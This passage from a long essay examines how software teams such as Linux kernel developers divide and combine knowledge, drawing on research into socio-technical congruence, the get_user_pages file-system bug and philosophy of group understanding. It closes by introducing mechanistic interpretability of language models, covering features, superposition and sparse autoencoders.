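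The Linux documentation's answer is to have a second maintainer, though most of the entries sampled earlier name only one. The GitHub study gives a rough idea of how much a second key person helps. Projects with a single key developer made up 55 per cent of the sample but 66 per cent of the projects that lost all their key developers, so they were about 1.6 times as likely to lose everyone as the others. Key developers evidently do not decide independently whether to leave. If they did, and each had a one in five chance of leaving, a project with two would have a one in 25 chance of losing both, and a project with one would be five times as likely to lose everyone. Their decisions may be linked because they work for the same company or lose interest in the same ageing program.

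This is only a loose test, because two key developers may each know a different half of the code. To protect fan.c, a project needs a second person who knows that file, and code review is one way to get one. Mirsaeedi and Rigby suggested in 2020 that projects should choose reviewers partly for what they would learn. *Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover into Code Review Recommendation* (2023) developed the idea into programs that recommend reviewers. It found that an average of 79 per cent of a project's files are at risk from turnover if only authors count as knowing a file, and that the figure falls if reviewers count too. It also cites separate studies at Google and Microsoft in which reviewing doubled the number of files that developers knew.

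Some of that improvement comes from counting a review as knowledge. Under that definition, every extra reviewer lowers the number of files at risk, even one who approved the patch without reading it. The idea is still plausible, as Joon's case suggests, and it adds little work because projects review code anyway. It fits a company better than Linux, because a company can assign somebody to review a file in order to learn it, whereas Linux depends on whoever chooses to answer the e-mail.

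Planning for a particular person's departure has been measured most directly, with modest results. Rigby and colleagues suggested successors for departing developers based on who had worked on the same files. The suggested successor was the person who actually took over 48 per cent of the time at Avaya and 34 per cent in Chrome. Having such successors cut the expected loss by at most 15 per cent.

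## Whether people coordinate where the code requires it

Even if a project has an expert for every file, a change to one file can break another when nobody tells the second file's expert. Researchers study this problem by checking whether the people who work on interdependent parts of the code talk to each other.

### Conway's law

*Conway's law* is the thesis that the structure of a system copies the way its designers communicate. In 1967 the computer scientist Melvin Conway sent a paper on it to the *Harvard Business Review*, which rejected the paper because he had not proved his thesis. The magazine *Datamation* printed it in April 1968 as *How do committees invent?*. Fred Brooks named the law in *The Mythical Man-Month*, his book on managing software projects.

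Conway argued that organising a design team rules out some designs, because the people who would have to work them out together cannot communicate. Suppose the slow temperature sensor in Daniel's laptop has its own driver, written by somebody at another company. The tidiest solution might be for that driver to report how slow the sensor is. But if Daniel has no contact with the driver's author, he will put a three-second delay into fan.c instead.

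Group size also affects coordination. In *How do committees invent?*, Conway criticised the accounting habit of treating two people working for a year as equal to a hundred people working for a week. Two people form one pair and a hundred form 4,950, so the larger group has far more possible conversations, and more of them can be missed.

Conway's law predicts what kind of design an organisation will produce, but not whether the design will be good. Mauerer, Joblin and colleagues (2021) point out in *In Search of Socio-Technical Congruence* that the law doesn't predict what happens if an organisation breaks it. Two teams that never talk might each write their own version of the same function. The code would match the organisation, but the project would have two versions to maintain. The claim that the code's structure follows the organisation's is therefore separate from the claim that a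 project does better when the two match.

A product's design may also shape the organization that builds it. *Architectural Correspondence or Architectural Misting* quotes Sanchez and Mahoney's 1996 argument that "products design organizations", because the design largely determines who has to coordinate with whom.

### Five pairs of programs

MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012) tested the first claim, often called the *mirroring hypothesis*, in *Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures*. They compared pairs of programs that do the same job. In each pair, one program came from an open-source project, usually with dozens or hundreds of contributors in many countries, and the other came from a small team, usually inside one company. If Conway was right, the scattered contributors should have produced code whose parts depend less on each other.

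MacCormack and his co-authors used a measure called *propagation cost*, the average share of a program's files that a change to one file could affect, directly or through a chain of function calls. Suppose file 1 calls a function in file 2, and file 2 calls a function in file 3. A change to file 3 could affect all three files, a change to file 2 could affect files 1 and 2, and a change to file 1 could affect only file 1. The average is two files out of three, or 67 per cent.

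| Type of program | Open-source project | Close-knit team |
|---|---|---|
| Personal finance | GnuCash: 7.7% | MyBooks: 47.1% |
| Word processor | AbiWord: 8.3% | StarWriter: 41.8% |
| Spreadsheet | Gnumeric: 23.6% | StarCalc: 54.3% |
| Operating system | Linux, 6,675 files: 7.2% | Solaris, 12,081 files: 22.6% |
| Operating system | Linux, 1,032 files: 7.2% | XNU (Apple), 994 files: 24.8% |
| Database | MySQL: 11.3% | Berkeley DB: 43.2% |

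The open-source program had the lower propagation cost for all five kinds of program, which would happen by chance about 3 per cent of the time. Calls between files formed longer chains in the programs from close-knit teams, though those programs did not consistently contain more direct calls. Even in Linux, with a propagation cost of 7.2 per cent across 6,675 files, changing an average file could affect about 480 others, too many for one developer to consult the experts on all of them.

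Gnumeric had a much higher propagation cost than the other open-source programs, so the researchers looked at who had written it. One person had made almost 40 per cent of the changes, and four people had made about 70 per cent. In the Apache web server, which has a propagation cost below 1 per cent, the top four had made less than a quarter. Although Gnumeric was open source, it came from something like a close-knit team, as the hypothesis would predict. But the number of contributors had also fallen from more than 50 a year to between 10 and 15, and the researchers suggest that the tangled code may have put people off, in which case the code shaped the organisation.

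The same doubt applies to the whole comparison. People who share an office can easily ask about each other's code and start relying on it, so connections between parts of the code may accumulate. But volunteers may also avoid programs they would have to understand completely before changing anything. The open-source projects in the study were all large and widely used, so it excludes any that failed because nobody could understand the code well enough to contribute.

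The pairs were not perfect matches either. Few companies let outsiders read their code, so the researchers sometimes used the first open release of a program that a company had written privately. They matched programs by size rather than by features. They also counted contributors without recording who talked to whom, so the study supports Conway's law only loosely. It suggests that scattered groups write more modular code, but not that the boundaries between modules in Linux match gaps in communication between its developers.

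### Calculating who needs to talk

To test the second claim, researchers need to know which people should be talking. Cataldo, Herbsleb and Carley worked this out from the code in studies published in 2006 and 2008. Their *socio-technical congruence* is the share of the coordination that the code's dependencies call for that takes place. The calculation starts with two tables of zeros and ones:

- TA has a row for each person and a column for each file, with a 1 where the person works on the file.
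- TD has a row and a column for each file, with a 1 where the file in the row depends on the file in the column.

Multiplying them gives a third table, which shows who needs to coordinate:

CR = TA × TD × TAᵀ

TAᵀ is TA with its rows and columns swapped. The first multiplication finds the files that each person's files depend on, and the second finds the people who work on those files. Congruence is the fraction of pairs in CR who coordinated.

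Suppose that Ann, Bob and Cal own files 1, 2 and 3 from the earlier example, so file 1 depends on file 2, and file 2 depends on file 3. Each person has one file, so CR looks just like TD with names in place of file numbers:

| | Ann | Bob | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bob | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ann needs to coordinate with Bob, and Bob with Cal. If only Ann and Bob talk, congruence is 1/2.

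Two files can depend on each other even if neither calls the other. File 1 might save data in a format that file 3 reads. Anyone who changed the format would have to change both files, and the commit history would show them changing together. If the researchers count that as a dependency too, Ann and Cal also need to coordinate. Congruence then drops to 1/3, even though the code and who talks to whom have stayed the same.

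The basic measure also doesn't reflect how much two people's work overlaps, since a pair with one link between their files counts as much as a pair with fifty.

Wagstrom and Herbsleb write in *Individualized Socio-Technical Congruence* that a congruence score for a whole team can confuse its members, because they cannot see how their own behaviour affects it. In their example, Ann has talked to everyone she needs to, Bob to one of the two people he needs to, and Cal to nobody. A team told only that its score is 1/2 would not know that Bob and Cal should talk.

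### Changes that take longer

Cataldo and his co-authors found that developers resolved *modification requests* (requests to fix or change something) significantly faster when they coordinated where the code required it. Function calls and shared data appeared to matter far less in determining where coordination was needed than other links between files, such as having been changed together in the past.

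That fits the file format example. A call is visible in the code, so Ann can follow it to Bob's file. No call shows her that Cal's file depends on her data being in a certain format, so she may find out only when something breaks.

Cataldo and Herbsleb later examined software failures as well as productivity in *Coordination Breakdowns and Their Impact on Development Productivity and Software Failures*. According to Mauerer and colleagues, the main studies by Cataldo's group together covered two projects, 154 developers and eight years of development.

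MacCormack and colleagues describe similar studies of physical products. Sosa and colleagues found that a jet engine's designers mostly communicated where its parts met, but that mismatches were more likely when a dependency crossed a team boundary. Gokpinar and colleagues found that car parts were of higher quality when their teams' communication matched the parts' connections to other parts.

All of these studies are observational, so something other than talking may explain their results. A team with time to answer questions probably also has time to fix faults, and an easy change may involve people who already know each other.

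In 2011, Kwan, Schröter and Damian studied 151 developers at seven sites who worked on IBM's Rational Team Concert, a tool for software teams. They tested whether congruence, the extent to which people coordinate where the code requires it, predicted successful builds, which are attempts to turn the current source code into a working program. Congruence was related to success only for some types of build, and in some situations higher congruence went with more failures. Many builds with a congruence of zero succeeded. This may be because developers talk more when they expect trouble.

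### The organisation chart of Windows Vista

In 2008, Nagappan, Murphy and Basili, in *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, used Microsoft's management structure to predict failures in Windows Vista. For each of 3,404 binaries (compiled files), they calculated eight measures. They explain them with an imaginary company of 100 people, where 32 engineers made 250 edits to one binary:

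| Measure | Value in the example | Better when |
|---|---|---|
| Current employees who edited the binary | 32 | Low |
| People who edited it and have left | 0 | Low |
| Number of edits | 250 | Low |
| Level of the lowest manager whose staff made over 75% of the edits | 2 (0 is just below the head) | High |
| That manager's staff as a share of the division | 7 of 30 | Low |
| Share of the edits made in that division | 200 of 250 | High |
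| That manager's staff as a share of everyone who edited it | 5 of 32 | High |
| Divisions that made over 10% of the edits | 2 | Low |

By Brooks's calculation, 32 engineers form 496 pairs who might need to talk. If most of them work for the same low-level manager, they presumably meet, and the manager can settle disagreements, but engineers from several divisions may not know whom to ask.

Nagappan and his co-authors fitted a model to two thirds of the binaries and tested it on the rest, and repeated this with 50 random splits. On average, 87 per cent of the binaries that the model flagged really were prone to failure after release, and it found 84 per cent of all such binaries. The researchers also compared it with models based on more familiar measures:

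| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational structure | 86.2% | 84.0% |
| Churn | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Complexity | 79.3% | 66.0% |
| Dependencies | 74.4% | 69.9% |
| Test coverage | 83.8% | 54.4% |
| Bugs found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% |

For every 1,000 failure-prone binaries, the organisational model would find 840 and raise about 130 false alarms, while the churn model would find 799 and raise about 220.

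That is a real improvement, but it may not all come from the organisation chart. One of the eight organisational measures is the number of edits, which is also one of the three measures in the churn model. Another is the number of engineers, and files with more contributors tend to have more bugs anyway. A statistical procedure that discards useless measures kept all eight, so the chart probably adds something, but the paper doesn't show how much.

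None of the Vista study's eight measures records communication. Two engineers in different divisions who talked every day would still count as distant. The study therefore shows that organisational structure can predict failures, but poor communication is only one possible reason.

### Twenty-five open-source projects

Mauerer and colleagues measured communication directly and on a much larger scale. They studied 25 open-source projects with 25 to about 1,350 contributors each, including Hadoop, Spark and Subversion. Most of the projects had histories of several years. The researchers divided each history into three-month periods and looked for pairs of people who had changed the same file, or who had changed different files, one of which depended on the other. They then checked whether each pair had communicated on the project's mailing list or in its issue tracker.

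To test whether these patterns arose by chance, the researchers first rewired the links between people and files at random many times, keeping the number of links each person and file had. The real projects almost always differed clearly from the random versions, so the patterns were not just a result of how many people and files there were.

They then tested whether files with better congruence had fewer bugs for their size, or less churn, after allowing for the number of lines, the number of developers and the complexity of the code. They defined dependency in three ways: by calls and similar links, by changes made together, and by similar wording in the code and comments. The results hardly differed between the three definitions. Congruence rarely had more than 10 per cent of the total weight in the models, and often less than 5 per cent. It also helped in some periods and hurt in others,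 with no visible pattern. Only the number of lines and the number of developers consistently mattered.

Any effect might appear only after a delay, so Mauerer and colleagues also compared congruence in one period with bugs in the next, and bugs in one period with congruence in the next. Neither comparison showed a substantial relationship. The second result also counts against the idea that bugs make people talk more, at least in these projects. The researchers advised managers to spend their limited resources on things like automated testing instead of on changing who talks to whom.

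The paper's figures for HBase, a database, suggest another reason for the weak result. They imply that the average congruence of a file was about 10 per cent at most. For the typical file, none of the pairs who should have communicated had done so on record. If nearly every file has a congruence close to zero, a model has little variation to work with, and the rare exceptions may be unusual in other ways. The figures also count against the view that congruence is essential, because HBase kept going for ten years with no recorded communication between most of those pairs.

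Mauerer and colleagues don't think their results contradict Cataldo's. In one study by Cataldo's group, the coefficients were −0.05 for a form of congruence, −0.4 for the priority of a request and 0.31 for the size of the change. They concluded that congruence had a real but minor effect, and that a manager could speed up a change more easily by raising its priority. This comparison is only fair if the variables are on similar scales. Congruence can't go above 1, whereas a priority or a number of lines can go much higher.

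### Why the studies disagree

The definition of a dependency changed the result in Cataldo's study, and it changed Ann, Bob and Cal's score from 1/2 to 1/3. But it can't explain what Mauerer and colleagues found, because they tried three definitions and got nearly the same answer with each. The choice of outcome may matter more. Cataldo's clearest result was about how long changes took, while Mauerer's group counted bugs and churn. If Ann can't find Cal, she may spend two days working out the file format by herself and get it right, so her change would take longer without adding any bugs.

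Studies also differ in what they count as communication. Mauerer and colleagues could see only messages in public archives. They thought it implausible that developers used other channels much without saying so in public, which is probably right for decisions about what goes into the code. But developers can also coordinate without exchanging messages. Joon learned about fan.c by reading other people's patches on the mailing list, and a study of replies would have missed him until he answered somebody. A comment above the delay, or an automatic test that fails when somebody removes the delay, would warn every later developer without a conversation.

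People don't need to discuss every dependency. MacCormack and colleagues trace this idea to David Parnas, who proposed *information hiding* in 1972. Programmers hide each module's inner workings and give other modules a small set of functions that rarely change. Ana could fix the Rockchip driver without writing to the people who wrote the functions it calls, because she relied on the functions' names and documentation. By the congruence measure, she still needed to coordinate with anyone who worked on those functions in the same period. Researchers therefore count some conversations as missing that good design has made unnecessary.

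In their 2016 review of 142 studies of mirroring, the tendency for ties between people to match the technical dependencies in their work, Colfer and Baldwin found that companies and industries mostly fit the pattern but open collaborative projects often did not. They suggested that digital tools let people coordinate without the usual ties. This is compatible with MacCormack's finding that open-source programs are more modular, because a program can be modular as a whole even if many pairs of people who work on connected files never communicate.

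Even inside a company, developers don't always communicate when their modules depend on each other. *Why do product and organizational architectures misalign* followed a business program through 13 versions in 60 months and found that these gaps were more common when the work was routine, when the engineers were in different places and when a deadline was near. The gaps in routine work are probably harmless, but those caused by a deadline are more worrying because people may have skipped conversations they needed.

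*Development Bursts, Socio-Technical Congruence, and Delivery* argues that congruence matters most in short episodes when many people change the code at once, and that research overlooks these episodes if it assumes congruence changes only slowly. In *Decaying Socio-Technical Congruence as a Method to Account for Architectural Changes*, Wagstrom, Herbsleb and Carley (2009) gave older links less weight and found that a small amount of this decay made the measure explain more in a large open-source community.

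The files in the projects Mauerer and colleagues studied were neither very tangled nor very independent, and they suggest that congruence might matter more in programs at either extreme. This seems likely for tangled code, where a developer can't rely on a stable set of functions and has to ask other developers. Central parts of the Linux kernel, such as memory management, may be more tangled than its drivers, but none of these studies compared them.

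A project also can't work out from a low score alone what to change. Bob and Cal could start talking, which would raise their team's congruence from 1/2 to 1. Bob could also take over file 3, so that the only dependency between people would be the one between him and Ann. That would raise the score to 1 too, but Bob would then own two of the three files, and the project would be in more trouble if he left. If Cal instead wrote clear documentation for the functions Bob uses and promised not to change them, the two might never need to talk, but the team's score would stay at 1/2.

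## Whether a team can understand what no member understands

A team that divides a program well can avoid many conversations, but some questions need knowledge that two people hold separately. Suppose the fan in one of the laptops never slows down after a kernel update. Joon knows that the code in fan.c restarts its three-second wait whenever the sensor reports heat. Mei, who works on the code that runs background jobs, knows that the new release runs a short job every two seconds. Neither can explain the noise alone. If they exchange e-mails, they can work out that each job warms the processor a little, which restarts the wait before it ends.

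Joon and Mei have *distributed understanding* of the noise. A group has distributed understanding for a task if no member knows enough to do it alone, but the members together do and can combine what they know in time to be useful. If Joon and Mei had never heard of each other and nobody would think of connecting them, their knowledge would be scattered. The definition has to mention the task because the two of them can explain this noise but can't promise that the fan will never fail in some other way. Once they have exchanged e-mails, each has the whole explanation, and the understanding is no longer distributed.

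If Joon trained two colleagues until each could explain all of fan.c, the project would cope better with his departure, but all three would have the same understanding, so it wouldn't be distributed among them. A written record isn't distributed understanding either. The mailing list archive might contain a message from Joon about the wait and one from Mei about the jobs. Anybody who read both could explain the noise, but until somebody does, nobody understands it. The MAINTAINERS file can help people combine what they know by helping a stranger find Mei, but it doesn't contain her knowledge, and it is no use if she has forgotten why she added the job.

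### How teams divide what they know

*A field study of the software design process for large systems* (Curtis, Krasner and Iscoe, 1988) is based on interviews with people from 17 large projects. The systems were mostly military and usually took hundreds of people five years or more, according to C2 Wiki's *Field Study Of The Software Design Process For Large Systems*, which collects quotations from the paper. The paper examines three problems: changing and conflicting requirements, breakdowns in communication, and the "thin spread" of knowledge about the application. Few of the programmers writing software for a radar, for example, might know much about radar.

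But these projects divided their knowledge unevenly. In many, one or two people, usually senior systems engineers, took the main responsibility. Such a project depends partly on understanding spread across the team and partly on a person who understands much more of it than anyone else.

Asking a colleague also interrupts their work. Venolia, DeLine and LaToza (2005), in *Software Development at Microsoft Observed*, gave developers a list of possible problems. The most common were understanding the reasons behind a piece of code (66 per cent), having to switch tasks because of requests from teammates or managers (62 per cent), and keeping track of changes elsewhere that affected their own code (61 per cent). The first two probably make each other worse, since a developer who asks why some code was written a certain way interrupts someone else.

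*Maintaining mental models* (LaToza, Venolia and DeLine, 2006) reported that developers worked hard to recover unwritten knowledge from code and teammates but then kept it only in their own memory, so the next person with the same question had to start again. Researchers at Bell Labs had already called such knowledge "folklore" in *Managing Design Knowledge to Provide Assistance to Large-Scale Software Development* (1992).

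The psychologist Daniel Wegner coined the term *transactive memory* for an arrangement in which the members of a group remember different things and also remember who remembers what, so that each can use what the others remember. Wegner, Erber and Raymond tested this in 1991 with people in dating relationships, who memorised material either with their own partner or with somebody else's. When the experimenters didn't assign subjects, the real couples remembered more than the pairs of strangers. When the experimenters told each person which subjects to remember, the strangers did better, presumably because the assigned division interfered with the one the couples already had. If programmers are similar, an official list of who knows what should help a new team more than an established team.

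Faraj and Sproull (2000), in *Coordinating Expertise in Software Development Teams*, studied 69 software teams. They measured how well members knew where expertise was, recognised where the team needed it, and applied it. Teams that did this well performed better, even after the researchers controlled for how much expertise each team had. But they surveyed the teams only once, so performing well may also have helped members learn who knew what. Kuduravalli, Faraj and Johnson (2017), in *A Configural Approach to Coordinating Expertise in Software Development Teams*, later studied 71 teams and found that neither strict central control nor substantial decentralisation was best overall, although teams coordinated better when many members took part in design.

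A team can also depend less on combining its members' knowledge if each member knows more. Corbet (2018), in LWN's *Weekly Edition for May 3, 2018*, reports that Andrew Morton, who then ran memory management in Linux, said the subsystem was doing well because its developers were generalists, and that splitting it among several maintainers might create silos. But even a generalist in memory management needs help from people who write file systems, and most of the kernel's authors work in only one of its large parts.

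### Knowing on trust

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that much of what people know depends on trusting others. One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors. The experiment took too much time and too many kinds of expertise for any one of them to do alone, so each had to accept results for which only colleagues had the evidence. Hardwig thought that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or the group knows it and no single member does. He found both easier to accept than the idea that nobody knew the result.

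Linux depends on the same kind of trust. On Hardwig's account, Torvalds can know that Ana's fix to the Rockchip driver works without having read it, because he trusts the maintainers who passed it on.

Understanding seems harder to pass on. Another philosopher, Duncan Pritchard, imagines a child whose father tells him that faulty wiring burned down their house. The child now knows why the house burned down but doesn't understand why, because he has no idea how wiring can start a fire. Petra would be like the child if Joon told her only that the delay in fan.c is there "because of the slow sensor". She could repeat the reason, and even reject a patch because of it, but she couldn't say whether a laptop with a faster sensor needs the delay.

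Philosophers disagree about whether a group can understand something that its members don't. In *Group understanding* (2021), Kenneth Boyd distinguishes two views and finds serious problems with both. On the deflationary view, a group understands something only if most or all of its members do. On the inflationary view, a group's understanding need not depend on that of its members.

Much of the disagreement is about what understanding is. Alison Hills, in *Understanding Why* (2016), ties it to abilities, such as explaining something in one's own words and working out what would happen in a similar case. If that is all understanding takes, a group that can do these things together plausibly has it. Sven Delarivière's *Collective Understanding* (2020) defends group understanding on roughly these grounds. Jonathan Kvanvig, by contrast, describes understanding as grasping how the pieces of a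 body of information fit together, and grasping sounds like something that happens in one person's mind. The cause of the fan noise became clear when Joon or Mei saw how the two facts fitted together, which looks like ordinary individual understanding reached with someone else's help.

But they might have fixed the fan without either of them seeing that. Suppose Mei asks everyone who writes fan drivers to ignore very short rises in temperature, because they have caused trouble in another driver. Joon's employer makes the change and the fan slows down again, but nobody in the group could say why it was noisy. So a group can sometimes repair a thing that neither it nor its members can explain, and whether it understands that thing may depend on whether the task is to repair it or explain it.

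### Pinned memory and file systems

A bug in how two parts of the kernel interact took years to explain. It affects programs that *map* a file into memory, which lets them change the file's contents there like any other data. The kernel divides memory into *pages*, usually of 4,096 bytes, and the file system later saves the changed pages to the disk. The file system needs notice before a page changes, because it may have to reserve disk space, which can fail if the disk is full. The kernel therefore leaves the page read-only after each save. When the program next tries to write to it, the processor triggers a *page fault*, and the kernel notifies the file system before the program continues.

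A function called get_user_pages bypasses this protection. Drivers use it to let a device, such as a fast network card, put data directly into a program's memory (over a network, this is called *remote direct memory access*, or *RDMA*). The function keeps the pages in memory while the device needs them, which developers call *pinning*. As Corbet (2023) explains in *The ongoing trouble with get_user_pages()*, the read-only setting applies only to the program's own access, so the kernel and the device can still write to the page after the file system has saved it.

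John Hubbard, an engineer at NVIDIA, was working on several customers' bugs with this cause in 2018. Hubbard described roughly this sequence for ext4, a widely used Linux file system:

1. A driver calls get_user_pages for pages that belong to a file, and the device starts writing to them.
2. While the device is working, the kernel disconnects some of the pages from the file system and drops their *buffers*, the records that link a page to its place on the disk.
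3. The device finishes, and the driver marks the pages as changed.
4. When ext4 tries to save them, it finds a changed page without buffers. Its developers had treated this as impossible, so the code deliberately crashes the kernel.

File-system developers had seen the crashes for years but could not explain them. Jan Kara, a developer at SUSE, found the cause. In *Filesystem crashes due to pages without buffers*, Kara (2018) wrote that the reports had been confusing because both parts of the kernel seemed to do the right thing. The file systems attached buffers when a program first wrote to a page, and the code that frees memory did not remove the buffers from a changed page. The file-system developers had missed that a page could still change after the file system had saved it and the program had lost permission to write to it. Kara warned that this could cause lost or corrupted data as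 well as a crash.

Chinner (2018), an expert who works on the XFS file system, read the explanation but at first saw a different fault. He replied in the same thread that this looked like a basic bug in the code that frees memory, which should never try to free a page still in use. Kara answered that removing the buffers only exposed the problem, and described a second sequence in which the buffers stayed and the data could still be corrupted. About four hours after his first reply, Chinner suggested a marker to protect such pages until the device had finished. Although the explanation had taken years to find, explaining it to Chinner, who already knew part of it, took less than a day.

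Repairing the fault was much harder. Kara, in *get_user_pages() and filesystems*, went through the obvious solutions:

- The kernel could delay saving a page until the device had finished. But that might take hours, and the kernel's record of each page had no room to note that a device was using it.
- Developers could change all the code that relied on pages staying unchanged. Kara thought this possible, but very tedious and not worth the long-term maintenance.
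- The device could write to a separate copy, which the kernel would copy into the file afterwards. The new data would then be missing from the file until the device finished, and it was unclear what should happen if the file disappeared in the meantime.

He asked for ideas from the developers of file systems, memory management and RDMA. A year later he wrote in a joint proposal with Hubbard and two others, *get_user_pages() pins in file mappings*, that there was still no coordination, "or even awareness", between a file system saving a page and whoever was changing it through get_user_pages. *DMA and get_user_pages()* (2018) described several parts of the kernel as responsible for the same memory. Corbet (2019), in *Some slow progress on get_user_pages()*, added that nobody had ever fully specified how the function should work with file systems.

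The developers then added a function, pin_user_pages, which marks the pages it pins. According to the kernel documentation's *pin user pages*, it is the right choice for memory that devices access directly. The page's record has no spare room, so each pin adds 1,024 to the count of the page's users. Corbet (2022) reports in *Page pinning and filesystems* that a page with many ordinary users, such as one from a library that nearly every program loads, can therefore look pinned when it isn't.

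### Four years after the explanation

In February 2022 the automatic tester Syzbot triggered the same crash in an Android kernel. Jones (2022), in *kernel BUG at fs/ext4/inode.c:2620*, reproduced it on the latest release. His search for the commit responsible seemed to lead to a change in file-system code, but the underlying conflict was much older.

Ted Ts'o, the maintainer of ext4, knew about Kara's explanation but guessed that hardly anybody used RDMA with files on ext4, since users would have complained about the crashes. Hubbard (2022) replied in the same thread that customers were doing this. The crashes happened reliably only on installations the size of a supercomputer, and even there people did not always find the cause. Chinner (2022) wrote that he had bug reports for both XFS and ext4 going back years, and that most users no longer sent them because they knew the developers wouldn't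 support what they were doing. Ts'o (2022) wrote that he hadn't known XFS was crashing too. His own test on XFS had not produced a crash.

Hubbard, who had worked on the problem for years, also learned something when Ts'o explained why a file system needs advance notice. Hubbard answered that he knew the story well but heard a new detail every time, in this case about how ext4 groups its changes. They were all writing in the same e-mail thread, so a measure of socio-technical congruence would have counted them as coordinating, whether or not they had communicated the important facts.

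Ts'o changed ext4 to issue a warning instead of crashing, and to treat the page as unchanged, so the new data could still be lost. Ts'o (2022), in *ext4*, called the cause "technically a bug in mm/gup.c", the memory-management file that contains get_user_pages. In this version of the patch, posted two days after Hubbard's reply, Ts'o still wrote that he suspected such use was rare in real life. Hellwig (2022) approved the next version as a "short-term bandaid". According to Corbet (2023), Ts'o later thought the patch might have been a mistake, because without the crashes people had less reason to fix the real fault.

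At a developers' meeting in May 2022, Hubbard proposed that a driver should first take a *lease* on part of a file, which would warn the file system that the pages might change. According to Corbet's report of the meeting, several developers each knew part of the problem. Ts'o thought the idea would work for ext4. David Howells had tried leases for network file systems and given up. Chris Mason pointed out that Btrfs, another file system, calculates a checksum of each page, so the contents must not change until the save is complete. Josef Bacik thought leases would conflict with how Btrfs tracks changed pages. The session ended without a finished design.

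A year later Lorenzo Stoakes tried to block the dangerous use. His first version stopped get_user_pages from requesting write access to pages that belonged to files, except for some network hardware. He then narrowed the ban to long-term access, where trouble was most likely. By early May 2023 the developers had not agreed even to this partial ban.

### Four tasks

Fixing a driver usually needs no group understanding. Ana could manage alone as long as she could trust the descriptions of the functions she used, and everybody further up could know on trust that her fix worked. This fails when a description leaves out something important, as the one for get_user_pages did. A driver's author could have called the function correctly and still corrupted somebody's files. Debian's copy of *pin_user_pages.rst* now includes a warning that the kernel provides no special synchronisation between RDMA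 and the code that makes pages read-only. Authors who read it have a chance of avoiding the problem.

Predicting the effect of a change takes more people. A change to one file in Linux could affect hundreds of others, too many to check by hand, so developers rely on tests, on linux-next and on users who report regressions. When Stoakes proposed his ban, Christoph Hellwig worried about programs that read data from a disk straight into mapped files, and David Hildenbrand about some systems that run virtual machines. Jason Gunthorpe doubted that anyone was using either arrangement successfully, because people who tried soon ran into corrupted data and crashes. Together they produced a better list of risks than any of them had alone, which is the kind of ability Hills describes. But they could not settle what the ban would break, because that depended on programs none of them had seen.

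The group had most of the facts about the crash that crossed subsystems years before it had an explanation. Kara found the explanation by following a page through both parts of the code, and he described the sequence in only a few dozen lines. This supports the philosophers who think that understanding happens in individual minds, although others in the group could check his explanation and correct each other. The group also needed somebody willing to read code on both sides, which some jobs encourage. Oracle's Ksplice engineers, for example, write that patching completely different subsystems has taught them a lot about various areas. Kara's explanation was not enough for a repair, which had to suit ext4, Btrfs, network file systems and RDMA hardware at once. Nobody knew all of those well enough, and the developers' combined knowledge had still not produced a complete solution by 2023.

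Vouching that the whole kernel has no serious flaw requires knowing every part and every way the parts can affect each other. Suppose that in 2017 each developer had honestly vouched for their own code. The file-system developers could have confirmed that their code attached buffers whenever a program first wrote to a page, and the memory-management developers could have confirmed that get_user_pages kept pages in memory. Linux would still have corrupted files, even though both statements were correct.

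Checking every pair of subsystems would be an enormous job, because the 2,280 entries that Corbet tested in the MAINTAINERS file make about 2.6 million pairs. Most pairs consist of subsystems that have nothing to do with each other, but nobody has a complete list of those that do. This fault also involved more than two subsystems, since it required a driver, memory management and a file system. Years of use without complaints would be some evidence of safety, but Ts'o relied on a lack of complaints in 2022, when many of the affected users had stopped reporting the problem.

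Hardwig's account doesn't explain how a team could know something that no member knows, because knowing on trust still requires somebody to have the evidence. Torvalds can know on trust that Ana's fix works because Ana has tried it on her drives, but he can't know on trust that Linux has no serious flaw, since nobody has the evidence for that.

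## What divided understanding implies for explaining AI models from the inside

The companies that build large AI models would like to assure people that nothing inside their systems will do serious harm, an assurance nobody can give for Linux. They have less to go on than Linux maintainers, because somebody wrote every line of fan.c, and Daniel once knew why the fan waits. A large language model is a *neural network*, a program that turns text into numbers, puts them through many stages of calculation and predicts the next piece of text. Programmers write the procedure, but the result depends on a huge number of settings called *weights*, which a computer adjusts repeatedly during training to improve the predictions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model learns its capabilities without anybody designing them.

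*Mechanistic interpretability* is research that tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal parts and how they interact. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the most ambitious version of the goal as a complete account of the network's computation, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode (a program written out in plain steps). Sharkey and colleagues compare the work with reverse engineering an engine or a piece of software. In each case, people take the thing apart, work out what the parts do and test their conclusions, but a network is difficult even to take apart.

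### Features and circuits

As a network processes text, every stage of the calculation produces a list of numbers, called the network's *activations* at that point. A *feature* is a direction in these activations that represents some recognisable property, such as the text being in French. A *circuit* is a group of features, linked by weights, that together carry out one step of the computation. These definitions are still loose. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions of a feature and worked with one, but thought it important not to settle on a definition too early.

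In language models, a single number in the list, or *neuron*, rarely seems to stand for just one feature. Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to investigate why. One network had to store five features in two numbers and then recover them. When the features were often active, it stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely active, it stored more than two by letting their directions overlap, which researchers call *superposition*.

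Suppose a network has two neurons and three features: French text, recipes and dogs. It can represent each feature as an arrow in the plane of the two neurons' activations, with the arrows 120 degrees apart. To check for dogs, a later stage measures how far the activations extend along the dog arrow and replaces any negative reading with 0. If only one feature is active, its reading is 1 and the other two are −0.5, which become 0, so all three readings are correct. If two features are active, each has a reading of 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are active, the arrows cancel out and every reading is 0. The arrangement therefore works well as long as the features are rarely active together.

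Networks can also calculate with overlapping features. Elhage and colleagues trained one to compute the absolute values of 100 numbers with only 40 neurons. The obvious method uses two neurons per number, so 40 neurons could handle only 20 numbers. When most inputs were usually zero, the network handled more numbers than it had neurons. They warn that it is very unclear how far such results apply to real networks.

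Researchers can find the overlapping directions afterwards by training a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to rebuild the first network's activations as a sum of a few entries from a long list of directions. They then read the text that activates each entry and try to name it. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues did this for a one-layer language model in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) and published the features for anyone to browse.

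### Vouching for a model by listing its features

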